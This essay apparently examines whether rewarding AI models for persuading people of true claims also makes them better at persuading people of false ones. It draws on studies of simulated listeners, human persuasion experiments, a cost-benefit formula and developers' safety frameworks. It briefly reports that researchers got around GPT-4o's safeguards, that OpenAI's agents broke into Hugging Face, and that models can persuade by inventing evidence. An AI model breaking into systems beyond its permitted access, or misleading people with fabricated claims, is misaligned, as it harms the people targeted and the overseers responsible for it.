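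The wording of the listener's instructions also affects which errors it makes. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the person whose view was being challenged, it accepted an argument that had failed to persuade the real person in 38% of its judgments. When it predicted that person's reaction as an outside observer, that share fell to 9%, but the share of judgments in which it rejected an argument that had worked rose from 8% to 38%.

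Some model listeners can be persuaded without an argument. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. Repetition moved an ordinary model listener about 8 points more than GPT-5 did, on average. In one example about internet censorship, repetition raised the listener's belief from 3% to 92%, while GPT-5 left it at 3%.

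A persuader trained against a simulated listener that is swayed by repetition could learn to rely on repetition, which works equally well for true and false claims. The measured carry-over would then be close to 1, even if repetition had little effect on people. Simulated listeners can also make the carry-over look too small, because a model that already answers the question correctly may reject a false claim that would persuade an unsure person.

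Model listeners can also be much easier to move in one direction than the other. One of Moore and colleagues' listeners moved 92 points when GPT-5 argued that felons should regain the right to vote, but not at all when it argued the opposite. If this bias added the same amount to every copy's score, comparing copies that argue the same side would cancel it out. But if a listener never moves, its scores can't show that one copy argues better than another.

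### Building better listeners

Moore and colleagues built a listener that tracks its beliefs explicitly in a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked probabilities in which a change in one belief affects others. A language model breaks each message into separate points and judges which beliefs each point supports and how strongly. The network updates its probabilities, and the language model then writes a reply that fits them. This listener resisted simple repetition and was less biased toward one side. A model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for how humanlike they were, compared with 80 for real people's conversations and 65 for the ordinary model listener's.

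The evidence that it predicts people better is much weaker. In a test on one claim with 76 people, its average error was 0.143, compared with 0.145 for the ordinary listener. Moore and colleagues treat this as a pilot result. A language model still judges the strength of each point, so the invented studies and experts that sway the language model could affect the network too.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* instead specifies how a listener should reason with a formula. In one of its models, the odds that the listener gives a claim change like this:

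new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. An ideal Bayesian listener has α and β equal to 1. Suppose two listeners each give a claim a 40% chance of being true, then hear evidence of strength 3. The ideal listener moves to 67%, while one with a β of 0.5, who underreacts to evidence, moves to only 54%.

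The researchers trained small models to follow such formulas by rewarding them for reporting beliefs close to the calculated ones. This reduced their error by 26.5% on settings outside the training range. For stronger models, prompts based on the formula matched real Old Bailey verdicts roughly 5 to 9% better than prompts describing a judge's persona. With such listeners, researchers could check whether the carry-over changes when people underreact or overreact to evidence. But all the evidence in these games came from trial records, so the listeners never had to judge whether the persuader had invented it, which they would need to be able to do in a test of false persuasion.

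### What a simulated result could establish

Simulated listeners could provide good evidence that some skill carries over. The truth-trained copy would have to be better than the unrelated copy at persuading them of false claims, across several kinds of listener it had not trained with, including some that resist repetition. Simulated listeners would also make it practical to compare how quickly the copies learn, which would require far too many conversations with people.

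Results from simulated listeners would not show how large the carry-over would be with people. Finding no carry-over would not be very reassuring either, because the simulated listeners might have already known the answers or missed what people find convincing. A sensible plan would be to run the whole test on simulated listeners, then test the truth-trained and unrelated copies on people, with both true and false claims. If the simulated results correctly predicted which of these two copies people found more persuasive for true claims and for false ones, the simulated results for the other copies and conditions would deserve more trust.

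## Whether the carry-over is a reason not to train for truthful persuasion

No one appears to have published a test like this, so a developer considering a truth-conditioned reward has to decide without knowing how much of the persuasive skill would carry over to false claims. Writers on persuasive AI disagree about how dangerous more persuasive models would be. Most of them discuss persuasion or truthfulness in general, but their arguments also apply to this reward.

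### Arguments against the training

A model that can talk people into getting vaccinated is also useful to someone who wants to talk them out of it. The developer may intend only the first use, but other people can copy a downloadable model or get around a hosted model's safeguards, as Kowal and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Redirecting a persuasive model is probably cheaper than training one from scratch.

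The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an openly speculative essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, opens with a warning from AI safety writer Wei Dai about systems that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. People could then hardly join a discussion without risking having their values hijacked. The essay also suggests that people without trusted filters might dismiss elaborate arguments without considering them. That would make it harder to persuade people of true claims too, and training a model only on true claims wouldn't help much, because listeners can't see how a model was trained.

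Other objections would apply even if none of the persuasive skill carried over to false claims. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, the philosopher McKenna (2025) thinks some worries about persuasive AI are overblown, but fears that a few powerful actors could dominate the arguments people use to discuss moral and political issues. Under a truth-conditioned reward, the developer decides which claims count as true and which of them are worth arguing for. A model trained this way could therefore spread its developer's mistakes and priorities very effectively without ever arguing for something the developer believed to be false.

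### Arguments for the training

Most people use a model as its developer released it, so its usual behaviour affects them more than what a determined attacker could make it do. If training for truthful persuasion makes the released model better at correcting mistakes, many people benefit. Without this training, arguments for true claims may be less persuasive than arguments for false ones, because people spreading falsehoods can still optimise for persuasion.

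In *Project ideas*, Finnveden wants AI to be much better at helping people form accurate beliefs, and to be used less to persuade them of false ones. An AI-generated abstract of Finnveden's *What's important in "AI for epistemics"?* (2024) describes a related aim of making AI systematically better at communicating true beliefs than false ones.

Truth-conditioned training could widen that gap while making the model more persuasive about false claims. In an invented example, training raises a model's effect from 10 points to 14 on true claims and from 8 points to 10 on false ones. The truth advantage doubles from 2 points to 4, but the model also becomes 25% more persuasive when it argues for false claims. Supporters of the training can point to the wider gap, and opponents to the increase in false persuasion. That increase matters more when nobody argues the other side, as with most chatbots.

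*Truthful AI* (2021) has a different goal, which is to develop and govern AI that does not lie. It proposes ways to judge whether a statement is a "negligent falsehood", roughly a false statement that the system should have known to avoid. This standard applies to each statement a model makes, whereas a truth-conditioned reward depends only on whether the conclusion is true. Someone can therefore support truthful AI without supporting this reward, especially if it doesn't penalize dishonest arguments.

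### Methods that favour the truth

In his Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander calls a method of persuasion an *asymmetric weapon* if it works better for people who are right, and a *symmetric weapon* if it works equally well for anyone. Logical debate is asymmetric under ideal conditions, because sound logic can only prove true things. Rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric. For example, a health agency can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by research the company funded.

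If the carry-over is close to 1, truth-conditioned training mostly strengthens what Alexander calls symmetric weapons, which work as well for false claims as for true ones. That wouldn't necessarily be a reason to avoid it. Alexander thinks people should use symmetric weapons, if only because their opponents will, but warns that winning with them is a matter of luck. His long-term solution is to teach people to tell truth from falsehood.

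He also expects debate to work only when both people are willing to change their minds. Rewarding a model for moving a listener to a fixed answer doesn't train it to be open to persuasion. A developer following Alexander's advice might instead reward a model for helping listeners judge new claims correctly after the conversation. That would be harder to measure, but it would train the model to teach rather than win arguments.

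Stafford is more optimistic in *Language models are persuasive*. Commenting on the earlier political persuasion experiments, he argues that it's good news that models persuade mainly by citing evidence and making arguments, and not through magical wording. But citing evidence helps true claims more than false ones only if true evidence is more persuasive than false evidence, and newer experiments suggest that it often isn't.

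### How persuasive models already are

A developer might argue that truth-conditioned training would add little danger because models are already so persuasive. The best evidence of how persuasive they are now comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments in which an AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations.

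Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy issues and measured changes in agreement much as the earlier political persuasion experiments had. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to provide plenty of information. The AI persuaders moved participants about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The human results, in points, were:

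| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last comparison uses only the AI results from the second experiment. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and had another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement of 1 point could easily have been due to chance.

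In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased donations by 21.3 pence on average compared with the control conversation, while professional canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from writing longer replies more quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI's replies and limited them to roughly the debaters' length, it did no better than the coached debaters. With these limits, the AI also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

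Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, and participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). These results are correlational, and the participants discussed policy rather than claims with known answers, but the results still strengthen the earlier evidence that making many claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true.

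### Whether there is room for improvement

Models that beat expert humans may still have room to become more persuasive. Among participants who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. About half still did not support it after talking with the AI. In conversations followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a model could become much more influential just if its effects lasted longer.

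Models may also be able to persuade more with each claim. Coaching increased the debaters' checkable claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made roughly 4.6 afterwards. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters, perhaps because they chose better points or presented them better. A model that combined their skill with its own speed might be more persuasive than either, although each extra claim seems to add less.

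None of this shows that training would produce such improvements. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted existing models and did not train any. In the earlier political persuasion experiments, selecting replies with a reward model helped commercial models much less than open ones. The strongest models may be hard to improve with that method, and nobody knows how much better reinforcement learning would work.

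If the improvement is small, the training will do little harm but also little good, so the argument that models are already persuasive weakens both sides of the case. That argument matters more when comparing the models available to an attacker. An attacker who can already download an equally persuasive model gains nothing from another one, but one whose only other options are hosted models that refuse to promote falsehoods could gain a great deal from a downloadable model, even if it is no more persuasive than the hosted ones.

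### When the harm outweighs the benefit

A simple calculation shows when the carry-over would change the decision. Let h be the share of persuasive conversations in which someone uses the model to promote a falsehood, and c the carry-over. Let r be the harm from moving someone one point toward a false belief, divided by the benefit of moving someone one point toward a true one. If training adds g points on the true side, its average net benefit per conversation is:

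g × [(1 − h) − h × c × r]

Suppose the model has 1,000 conversations, 5% of them hostile. Training adds 4 points on true claims, and the carry-over is 0.5, so it adds 2 points on false ones. A false belief does ten times as much harm as a true one does good. The 950 honest conversations then add 950 × 4 = 3,800 units of benefit, and the 50 hostile ones add 50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 units of harm. The net benefit is 2,800 units, so the training is worthwhile.

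If a false belief were 40 times as harmful as a true one is beneficial, the hostile conversations would add 4,000 units of harm and the training would do more harm than good. The verdict changes when r reaches 38. It also changes if r stays at 10 but the hostile share rises above 16.7%. More generally, the benefit and harm are equal when:

h = 1 / (1 + c × r)

The table shows the hostile share above which the training does more harm than good:

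| Carry-over | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 33% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 17% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 1.0% |

With 5% hostile use and r = 10, the training is worthwhile at any carry-over below 1.9, so the developer probably wouldn't need to measure the carry-over precisely. If r is 100 instead, the carry-over would have to be below 0.19, and the developer would have good reason not to do the training without strong evidence that very little carries over.

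A larger training gain, g, increases the net benefit or harm but doesn't affect whether the result is positive or negative. Safeguards can affect that. If they stopped 80% of hostile conversations, false beliefs could be five times as harmful before the result turned negative.

The share of hostile use is hard to estimate, especially for a downloadable model whose developer can't see how people use it. Counting users would be misleading, because one propagandist could automate a million conversations. The share may also grow if training makes a model the most persuasive one available, because people who want to spread falsehoods may switch to it from weaker models. The harm would then include the whole difference in persuasiveness between their old model and the new one, not just the part that came from the training.

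The calculation also assumes that every honest conversation moves someone toward the truth by honest means. If the model invents evidence for true claims, the benefit is smaller. If people respond to persuasive AI by distrusting all arguments, that is a further harm the formula leaves out.

### How developers treat persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four main risks. The others in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion.

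In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework. It announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Under the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. False beliefs spread through separate conversations fit these criteria poorly, since the harm usually builds up slowly and people can sometimes correct it. But a harm also counts as "net new" if AI allows it at a scale or cost that wasn't possible before, and automated persuasion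 might meet that test.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the framework's removal of persuasion, which he considered one of the best features of the original version. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended the change. He thought OpenAI could reasonably handle malicious persuasion through its terms of service, and said the risk was vaguer than that of chemical or biological weapons and hard to evaluate before release.

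Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the revised framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Such tests would be especially useful for a model trained to argue for the truth, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make it argue for false claims instead.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, as a systemic risk. It has graded risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI says that monitoring after release may be a better response than testing models beforehand.

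Google does test for manipulation, as its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro shows. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework again in August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and its Astra model neared a critical level of cyber capability. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* describes plans for closer monitoring and stronger protections against dangerous cyber capabilities.

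Monitoring can help a company find coordinated campaigns on a model it hosts, but it's less suited to judging individual arguments. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that the line between rational and manipulative persuasion may be unclear, for instance when someone uses facts selectively. A company also can't monitor downloaded copies of a model, so for those models monitoring can't replace testing before release.
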